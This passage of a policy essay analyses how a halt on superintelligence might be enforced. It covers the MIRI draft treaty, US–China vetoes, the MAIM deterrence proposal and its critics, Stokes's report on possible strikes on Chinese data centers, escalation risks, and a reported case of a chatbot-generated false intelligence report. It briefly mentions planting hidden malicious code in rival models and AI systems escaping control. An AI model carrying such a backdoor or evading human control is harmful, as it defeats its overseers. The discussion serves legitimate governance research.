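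The holdout could also avoid training a forbidden model by downloading existing ones and using its chips to run them as AI researchers. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to building superintelligence. That judgment is now more than a year old. Scher warned in his talk that once AIs do most of the research, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone is running them for that purpose, which is much harder. The presumption about intent covers only projects that break the training limits, so the coalition would have to show that the holdout was aiming at superintelligence.

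Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, responds differently to nearly the same case, in which an outsider acquires enough chips for a run at the permitted limit and begins to build a site for them. Finke would let members withdraw with four months' notice so that they could stay ahead of the newcomer. Finke bases this figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, which took about four months. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's buildup. If that is right, 5,000 smuggled chips might not lead to enforcement, because members could start racing again instead.

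### When the accused is the United States or China

Suppose the United States suspects China of running an undeclared cluster. China has the same 36 hours and five days as any other state. If its explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask for a challenge inspection, but the Council's two members, the United States and China, must both agree, so China can refuse. China can also stop the Council from finding a violation, ordering the surrender of chips or calling for sanctions. The United States could do the same if China suspected it.

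That leaves intelligence and unilateral action. The draft has the United States and China each run their own verification program, and requires the Technical Body to pass everything it learns to both. The United States could impose its own sanctions or invoke Article XII without the Council. The whole agreement depends on these two countries, yet one might take a Protective Action against the other on suspicion, without a neutral finding of fact. China would have promised not to retaliate against a measured action, but it would judge for itself whether a strike on its territory was measured, so no sensible government would rely on that promise when planning an attack on a nuclear power.

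Scher and colleagues accept the veto because they think great powers will join only an agreement that serves their interests, and because a small Council can change the rules quickly. Inspections could still work, since a government would know that refusing one would look like evidence of guilt. They would work less well if the Council had two members and both were cheating, because neither would have much reason to press the other for inspections. Scher described how each government, on hearing that monitors were coming, might divert some of its chips and move a few of its best scientists into a secret project.

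*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, removes the veto. Its Article XII is almost identical, but its Executive Council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A majority can order an inspection or condemn a Protective Action, so neither the United States nor China could block either decision alone. But a vote still couldn't force either country to let inspectors into a building. Both governments would also be less likely to sign, because other states could outvote them on a matter of national security. The text comes with a warning that its authors are "not well-versed in international law" and that many of its numbers are guesses.

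Technology might do more than voting rules. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or build new chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them. Each could then shut down much of the other's computing power without bombing anything. They left these devices out of the draft, which relies on a minimum of deterrence, and they cite an estimate that secure controls on chips need another two to five years of development. A kill switch in a declared cluster also wouldn't shut down an undeclared one. Without such devices, Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

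### How near the United States and China are to an agreement

Scher and colleagues conceded that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, so they sketched a gradual path toward one. It begins with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second stage adds secure channels between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would negotiate limits on training and test ways of verifying them only in the third stage.

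In September 2026 the United States and China took a small step in this direction. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China responded favorably, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

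Despite its name, the dialogue has little in common with the MIRI draft. The American side uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and Trump has made clear that he wants to keep the American lead. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents, not comprehensive governance of AI. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for a report would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He thought China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up, which complicates any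 cooperation.

On 11 November the Russian state agency Sputnik reported, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was established and the warning channel was still being prepared. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The report does not mention a meeting, and it is unclear whether the exchange due by November has taken place. Bessent's plans include no limit on training or chips, so even if they all succeed, the two countries will have reached only the second stage of the path that Scher and colleagues laid out.

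## Deterrence by sabotage without a treaty

The MIRI draft depends on an agreement between the United States and China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how the two countries might hold each other back without one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

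### Why a rival would attack

A state with sole control of a superintelligence might develop weapons that no rival could match, and might even find a way to neutralize a rival's nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a superpower would not wait to see which happened, because either could destroy it. Promises would not reassure it much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

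The project they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research and development with no human involvement. If those AIs did years of research in a few weeks, a country that started only months ahead could gain a permanent lead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that such a gap will open. When they wrote, capabilities had been growing without sudden jumps, and China was about six months behind the United States and could very likely have stolen an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI companies are themselves planning for a recursion, and that governments can't stake their security on the companies being wrong.

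The attacks they have in mind cover the upper steps of the enforcement ladder. A state would begin with espionage to learn what its rival is doing. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for example by corrupting a training run, and go on to open cyberattacks and kinetic strikes on data centers. Beyond that, it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds other possibilities, including hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers, and setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States. All these kinds of attack are usually called "maiming."

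Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to consider sabotaging rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so most of their advice is about preventing sabotage from leading to war. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how their responses would escalate. They would build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would let rivals see enough to tell whether a data center was running consumer chatbots or being used to pursue superintelligence, and might eventually admit AI-assisted inspectors. They would also leave some of their most valuable technology open to attack, because a rival could take heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

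MAIM is therefore both a prediction and a recommendation, and Delaney separates the two. He breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70% likely).
2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
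3. If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole prediction. The figures are Delaney's judgment, not measurements. Though he does not draw this out, they also imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Someone deciding whether to encourage MAIM should give that possibility at least as much weight as the 25%.

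### Disabling the project instead of punishing the country

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. A state retaliates against the country that attacked it under MAD, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival finishes and targets only the project, at least on the lower steps of the ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, although most of it would be preventive.

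*Strategic Preemption* helps to show why the response has to come so early. In this game-theory paper, whose full title is *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of striking. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has a 50% chance of success, it is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 102. At a 5% chance, the prize must be worth at least 1,920. Nuclear powers keep π low by hiding and protecting their weapons, which makes a first strike unattractive. According to the paper, a race to build human-level AI has no equivalent deterrent, because the winner would be too dominant for the loser to retaliate. MAIM tries to solve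 this by having the side that is behind respond earlier, while it still can.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and find that MAIM clearly lacks four: a clear red line, a clear view of the threat, a reliable way to identify an attacker, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: the ability to retaliate after a first strike, the likelihood that retaliation succeeds, and the difficulty of losing control of the weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several of these don't apply, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and a government that expects sabotage to ruin its project has a reason not to start, whoever the saboteur is. This answers the points about retaliation and attribution well, but it doesn't address the others.

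For a threat of sabotage to work, rivals must be able to see a dangerous project and stop it in time. They must also roughly agree on what counts as dangerous, and the threatened state must believe they would act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (David Abecassis, 2025) adds that the threatened harm must outweigh what the state could gain from the project, which is difficult when the gain might be permanent security or world dominance.

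### Seeing the project and agreeing on the line

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals would often misjudge each other's progress. They can look for chips and data centers, but AI also improves through better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are harder to see from outside. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a new model design and do nothing. More spying would reduce these errors, but a state that discovers spies in its laboratories can't tell whether they came to monitor its progress or steal its methods. The state being spied on also has a motive to spread false information about its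 progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM would at least give states a reason to be more open. That is a fair defense against the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but doesn't show that MAIM would solve it. Abecassis finds the plan for openness circular. The threat of maiming is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, yet a state can't credibly threaten to respond to activity that it needs the inspections to detect. It could instead threaten something it can see, such as the rival's ordinary AI services or wider economy, but Abecassis thinks states would resist this as blackmail.

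Abecassis also worries that a recursion could finish before a rival noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt". Both sides rely on forecasts of something that has never happened, and the case for MAIM depends heavily on the slower forecasts.

Critics also object that the line is vague. One example Hendrycks has given of what should provoke a response is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could draw the line, because by then a state may be close to a decisive weapon. Drawing it earlier is difficult because AI abilities tend to advance together. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too, and its developers often can't predict how much better. They can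 also improve it considerably after training. A state could therefore approach a recursion in many small steps, none large enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get a jet shot down, but the risk probably makes it more careful.

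These examples give Hendrycks and Khoja's argument less support than it needs. Both sides recognize a blackout or a jet crossing a border when it happens, but a company automates its research gradually and in private. Vague threats should work better against a sudden, openly declared program than against a gradual one.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify the line through talks or, if those fail, through early attacks that show a rival it has gone too far. But covert sabotage is a poor way to send a message, because the victim may not know who did it or may take it for an accident. MAIM doesn't require attribution when an attack only has to make a project fail, but an attacker that wants its message understood has to admit what it did, at least privately, and accept a greater risk of retaliation.

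### Whether an attack would stop the project

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. A cyberweapon that destroys hardware would have to work on many kinds of equipment run by different organizations, and operators could cut the power before it spread. He notes that even Stuxnet, the American-Israeli computer worm, likely affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China usually sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly.

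*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organization RAND, argues that the threat of attack gives a state little reason to stop its project, because the state loses the project whether it gives it up or is attacked.

The formula for a nuclear first strike can make this more exact. Let π now be the chance that a project survives maiming, I its cost, and D any punishment beyond losing the project. Suppose the government thinks the prize is worth 100 times what it would spend. If D is zero, it will go ahead unless its rivals have at least a 99% chance of stopping it. If failure would also bring punishment equivalent to 50 times its spending, a 66% chance is enough to deter it. The numbers are invented, but they show why sabotage alone is a weak deterrent against a government that expects an enormous prize. They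 also show why a rival would be tempted to threaten more than the project, which is what Abecassis fears. A government that took loss of control seriously would value the prize less and be easier to deter.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja lower the standard for MAIM, saying it can be useful even if it fails to prevent superintelligence. They argue that minor attacks would show that a rival is serious, and that threats against a recursion in particular would push developers toward less risky methods. A state determined to continue would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it carried on anyway, the others would have proof of its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify these steps, which presumably include a larger attack. They don't believe a state would press on against such a response whatever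 the consequences, but they offer no evidence for this prediction.

Delay may still help a rival that is close behind a great deal, because the threat to it comes from the gap. If China were six months behind and set American AI back by six months, the two would be roughly level. Delaney also suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in American models, or claim that it had. The United States might then be afraid to use its own AI for military purposes, even if its training had not slowed at all. It is less clear whether an attacker could keep up the sabotage. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that each side would fix the weaknesses the other had exploited until no methods of sabotage were left.

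A state could also put its project out of reach by building data centers underground or spreading training over many sites, as Wildeford and Delaney mention. Hendrycks and Khoja think either would be hard to do soon. The hardware costs billions of dollars, and a large data center gives off too much heat to go underground easily. Security at most laboratories was remarkably lax in 2025, and tightening it would take effort away from the race. Their case is reasonable for the near term, but it weakens as developers learn to train powerful models with less hardware.

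Partial protection might make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to MAIM, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. This would be dangerously unstable because a rival would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing the other country.

Developers have good reasons to improve security regardless of MAIM, because weak security also lets terrorists and criminals steal models. Barnett and Scher observe that MAIM needs security strong enough to keep such groups out but weak enough to let rival states in. It is doubtful that anyone can set security that precisely. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of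 American AI, including commitments to respond with measures such as sanctions. Such a strategy would discourage the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

Two of the RAND critics have since developed alternatives that would make AI projects harder to disrupt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry and propose deterring conflict over AI by making the whole system of AI development more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with restraint and assurances on both sides, and avoid threats of preventive war. Resilience makes an attack less tempting but would also protect a reckless project, so it offers less to people who mainly worry about loss of control than to those who mainly fear a war between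 the great powers.

### Whether the threats would start a war

Arnold worries most about a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so concludes that it should attack first. Waiting for better intelligence is safer if the rival is not close to superintelligence, but could be fatal for a government if the rival is. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to act in a crisis.

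Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this danger comes from superintelligence, not MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' models or disrupting their work. Giving it milder options and making clear what would trigger them could make war less likely. They also reject Rehman and colleagues' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that disrupting it is self-defense.

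The reply is strongest if the only alternative is an unrestrained race, because MAIM's hotlines, remote data centers and gradual escalation would then probably help. MAIM looks worse if states could avoid the race altogether. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high where states rely on threats of sabotage and low under a halt. Barnett and Scher favor a halt, and the ratings are their own judgments, but it is hard to call a regime low-risk when rivals routinely prepare to attack each other's infrastructure.

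A state might also be too afraid of the consequences to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that an attack on American data centers could lead to nuclear war. They add that most people see training an AI as normal commercial activity and bombing a data center as an outrage, and that MAIM depends on almost the opposite view becoming common. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but MAD became believable after governments had seen what nuclear weapons do. If governments learned the equivalent lesson about superintelligence only once someone had built it, they would learn it too late for MAIM to work.

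### When the threat enforces a ban

MAIM protects a balance of power, so in principle it allows two rivals to advance together toward superintelligence as long as neither gets far ahead. A halt would forbid even this joint advance, though its supporters can borrow from MAIM. Delaney describes the hoped-for result as the United States and China developing superintelligence slowly and safely together while the threat of sabotage remains. Barnett and Scher reply that even if two countries stopped fearing each other, they could still rush ahead for economic reasons and lose control.

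A ban would make the line easier to draw. Abecassis wants rivals to draw it at advanced chip production or at the concentration of computing power in data centers, long before anyone automates research. Both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, and an earlier line gives the other side longer to respond, though it would delay some of AI's benefits. The MIRI draft takes this approach with its limits on training and unmonitored chips. A party that exceeded these limits could still claim that its work was harmless, but it could no longer claim that it didn't know the limits.

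Members would also have agreed to inspections, which removes much of the circularity that Abecassis found in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, see deterrence as a way to reach such an agreement. They say wary rivals wouldn't accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop cheating, and they expect mutual threats to make inspections attractive. Barnett and Scher likewise think that a sabotage regime with close monitoring and fewer chips would come to resemble the shutdown system they favor. That might happen, but mutual sabotage could just as easily leave each side unwilling to let the other's inspectors in.

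The attacker's motives would also look different. Under MAIM, a state that wrecks a rival's project may also be racing to build advanced AI, so the victim could reasonably suspect that the attacker only wants to win. A coalition enforcing a ban has given up the same technology. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to back down if China slowed its own AI too. A coalition's threat may also be more believable. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the ban on others. This seems right for the agreement's founding governments, but a government that joined mainly to get access to chips might not risk a war for it.

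But an attack also has to achieve more under a ban than in a race. A state racing to build AI may be satisfied with delaying its rival by six months because it can use the time to catch up. Under a halt nobody is supposed to catch up, so the same delay only postpones the danger. The coalition would have to attack again or follow the attack with a lasting measure, such as seizing the chips or cutting off the supply of new ones.

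Cheating could also become more tempting, because a state that breaks the ban while everyone else obeys it has no competitors. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that states publicly agree in advance to punish any defector by more than it could gain. He hopes that if a defection created a superintelligence broadly aligned with human values, the superintelligence would also use the agreement as guidance on how to remedy that defection. The threatened punishment, like any imposed after the fact, would work best against a state whose project failed or was caught early.

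The advantages of a ban are also smaller against a state that never joined, because the coalition would have to rely on the same espionage and weapons as a state practicing MAIM.

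## Coercing a nuclear-armed rival

Most writing on MAIM casts China as the country that falls behind and attacks. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers the opposite case in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Part of the report discusses what the United States might do if China came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI, which would perform at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, is a lower bar than superintelligence, but a country that had it could use it to speed up research toward superintelligence.

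In Stokes's scenario, the United States wants to stay ahead and keeps building AI itself, and he doesn't propose a halt. But a coalition that wanted to stop a Chinese project would have to choose among the same measures and would run the same risk of war with a nuclear power.

### What Stokes recommends and what he only lists

Stokes assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive. He works through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases may be hard to tell apart, because AGI may not arrive at one moment or be visible from outside. He also doubts that China is pursuing AGI as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley, though he thinks it is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. His scenario depends on a surprise breakthrough by a Chinese developer.

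Only one of his nine recommendations deals with intervening to stop China. He wants the government to run a scenario exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene". Officials would examine diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and kinetic attacks. They would have to work out which facilities to hit, which weapons to use, and how likely a strike would be to cause a general war.

Stokes says a country that has fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyberattack (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, partly because states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal conduct below the level of war (passage reproduced by the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg). His "final option" is missiles and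 bombs, which he considers the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. Conventional weapons can destroy a data center, but using them would cross what he calls a major threshold between the two countries.

So Stokes lists sabotage and bombing but recommends only that officials study them. A week after publication, he told an online audience that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Militaries plan for many wars they don't want, and the planning might well show that a strike would fail. But if China learned of the planning, Chinese developers would have a reason to hide or protect their data centers before the US government had decided anything.

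Theft is the only hostile act that Stokes tells the government outright to prepare for. He says the United States should be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets AGI first. He argues that China's own alleged theft of American technology would justify this, although he notes that American intelligence agencies haven't been organized to collect technological secrets for decades. Theft makes sense in a race, but it would defeat the purpose of a halt because a second country would then have the forbidden AI.

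Stokes also gives a reason not to rush, which is that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. Its government would have to turn AGI into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring military advantages. If those took years to develop, the United States could respond after China had AGI, and would have less reason to bomb anything beforehand. This argument doesn't apply if the main danger is loss of control, because an uncontrolled system could do harm before any government had learned to use it.

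### How the report became a call to bomb China

As with Yudkowsky's article in 2023, many people learned of the proposal from headlines. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes the instruction in its title to Stokes, who never gave it. The story also reports him as saying that the United States "should" try sabotage, while Wilkins's article says "could". Wilkins's own headline is close to accurate, but his first paragraph describes the idea as simply bombing the data centers "to smithereens". The error then spread to the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, where *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) states that critics widely consider "the recommendation" reckless. The entry was written by AI and does not represent the OECD's official views.

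*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, treats the report as advocacy of an attack and likens talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It notes that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and says extreme ideas could reach official policy the same way. The editorial is unfair to Stokes's recommendations, but its view of how Washington works is reasonable. A Chinese official trying to judge American intentions can't easily tell an option that a think tank wants studied from one that the government is starting to favor.

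TechRadar raises a better objection, which is that if the United States may bomb Chinese data centers because it can't trust China with AGI, China could claim the same right against American ones. Unlike a coalition enforcing a halt, the United States in Stokes's scenario couldn't answer that it had given up the technology too.

### From a limited strike to a large war

Suppose the United States destroys three Chinese data centers with conventional missiles and announces that it wants nothing more. The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) sets out four choices for each side in such a conflict: escalate, reduce the fighting without giving up its aims, concede the issue, or carry on as before. Escalation may mean more intense attacks, attacks in new places, or larger war aims. The American strike succeeds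 only if China concedes or can't rebuild, and China might escalate for several reasons.

China may not know that the strike is limited. An attacker often jams radar and hits air defenses so that its aircraft and missiles get through, and it would do the same at the start of a full-scale war. Suppose Chinese leaders begin by thinking that any American attack has a 20% chance of being the start of a general war. Suppose also that a general war would always open with attacks on air defenses, and that a limited raid would include them half the time. Once the air defenses come under attack, the chance of a general war rises to

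0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

These numbers are invented, but the measures that protect the attacker's pilots do make a raid look like a larger attack. Washington's clearest way to signal a limited strike would be to warn Beijing in advance and name the targets, but this would make the strike less effective, because China could use the warning to move chips, copy the model to another site and prepare its defenses.

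In the worst case, Chinese leaders would conclude that their nuclear forces would be attacked next. A four-volume RAND study of a possible war over Taiwan examines how American long-range conventional strikes could trigger or contribute to Chinese first use of nuclear weapons. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but its leaders might reconsider if they expected to lose those weapons. A raid on three data centers is much less threatening than a long campaign against military targets, but the threat would grow if the first raid failed and the United States kept attacking.

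A cyberattack involves no missiles, but China could still misread it. The attacker usually has to break in well beforehand, and the same access may allow it to either watch a data center or wreck it. Chinese technicians who found the intruder would have to guess which was intended. A data center also depends on power lines, telecommunications and software suppliers that may also serve the armed forces. An attack on its electricity could black out a radar station that the attacker didn't know was on the same line. If the same malicious code turned up in a military command network, officers might think the United States was trying to blind them before a larger attack. Stokes's view that cyberattacks are less likely to bring retaliation is plausible if the damage stays inside the data center, but an attacker can't guarantee that.

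Arnold fears a spiral in which each side moves early because it expects the other to. Such a spiral could begin with defensive steps. If Beijing thought that Washington was afraid of running out of time, it might spread its chips over more sites, put its forces on alert or speed up the project, and each of these would look to Washington like a final dash. In a severe crisis, China might even attack the bases from which it expected the American strike.

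Nobody would know exactly how much time was left. Participants in an expert forum, whose findings the Federation of American Scientists (2026) published, thought that definitions of AI based on benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or affect military outcomes. Those are better questions, but a foreign intelligence service would find it harder to answer them than to learn a test score. Participants also warned against describing the competition between the United States and China as a simple or symmetric race. Officials who describe it that way will probably underestimate how much time they have.

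Finally, leaders on both sides would find it hard to back down. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but Beijing didn't retaliate militarily, and Washington called the bombing a mistake and apologized. Neither government could explain away a deliberate strike on Chinese soil as a mistake. Chinese leaders would have to tell their public why they hadn't retaliated, and an American president who had called the project intolerable would have to explain why China was rebuilding it. Covert sabotage makes it easier for both to back down, since a government can keep quiet about an attack that the public hasn't noticed.

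A strike on a nuclear-armed rival would not necessarily start a large war. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other's territory for four days and then stopped. Nuclear weapons give leaders a strong reason to look for a way to end the fighting. But neither country was trying to take away something the other thought would decide its future, and China might see an attack on its most advanced AI that way. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, called it the height of recklessness to strike Chinese data centers over what they might be used for later. Someone who expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone may weigh the risks differently, but should still count a wider war as a realistic result of a strike.

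### A false report about a Chinese ship

Even a government that understood all these dangers could act on bad intelligence. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN story by Lillis and Cohen (2026), describes a case from that spring, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

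The report was false. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has issued no official statement.

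China could have responded to a boarding in many ways short of war, so Biddle's (2026) claim in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the episode could have led to human extinction is a stretch. Still, one analyst's error got as far as putting aircraft in the air because it looked like ordinary intelligence. A strike on mainland China would need the president's approval and presumably much more checking. But a boarding party can find out that it was wrong by opening a ship's containers, while a missile destroys most of the evidence about what a data center was doing.

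### What players did in RAND's exercise

Officials might skip the checking if they thought they had no time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It reports on six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which a simulated National Security Advisor led players through a crisis and they had to recommend a response to the president. The players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claimed to have crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for direct support.

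Players often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and also suggested giving the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed more about China. Players most worried about falling behind wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

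In the exercise, players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response than those who did not. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, which are slow partly because they give other people a chance to find mistakes. These players' plans therefore left the least room for checking the intelligence.

In their summary, Predd and colleagues mention neither sabotage nor military force, saying only that players weighed options that could help American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis. We can't conclude from this that players rejected an attack. The Chinese program had only just begun, and by the second turn an American company claimed to be ahead, so players had much less reason to attack than if China had been about to finish. The exercise therefore did not test the case Stokes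 worries about. In the exercises Abecassis had seen, players usually chose sabotage. Players' choices in such games probably depend a great deal on who is winning at the time.

### Riding out a rival's lead

A government could avoid most of this danger by making sure that it can survive reaching AGI second. Frelinger and Mueller argue for this in their AGI Rideout strategy. They think there is a serious risk in believing that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief drives an all-out race. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI development more resilient and find ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities as they changed. It would neither try to win the race nor restrict its pace, and its leaders would keep as many options open as they could.

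If this strategy worked, Washington would have less reason to strike early. A Chinese breakthrough would still be bad news, but officials could take the time to verify it, and Beijing would have less reason to expect a sudden attack. The United States can also begin the strategy without China's consent. Its main weakness is that it assumes defenses can keep up. A country with a large enough lead might develop new ways to attack faster than its rival could defend against them. The United States would then have given up its chance to intervene without gaining enough protection.

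American data centers that can survive an attack, and forces that can defeat Chinese drones, would also not stop a Chinese or American laboratory from building a system it couldn't control, because the strategy doesn't slow AI development. Better-protected networks might contain a rogue AI of fairly ordinary ability, but a superintelligence could probably get through defenses designed to stop people. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, but they don't say what the United States should do if it learns that China is about to train such a system. Resilience doesn't help it choose between sharing the evidence, offering to stop its own work if China does the same, and attacking.

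Mazarr comes closer to an answer because the mutual restraint he proposes could include not building the system at all. But both governments would have to agree to that, and if China refused, a coalition would still have to decide whether to use force. Resilience could be more useful if China had joined a halt and seemed to be cheating. A coalition that could withstand a temporary Chinese lead could spend some weeks pressing for an inspection instead of striking at the first suspicion.

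## Iraq, 1981 to 2003: a strike, inspections, sanctions and a war

No government has yet attacked another country's AI project to enforce a halt, so the closest evidence comes from weapons programs. Iraq is the most complete case because it faced every step of the enforcement ladder, though not in order. Israel sabotaged Iraq's reactor and then bombed it in 1981. A decade later the United Nations imposed an embargo and sent inspectors. American and British forces later bombed the country, and in 2003 they invaded it.

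### The strike on Osirak

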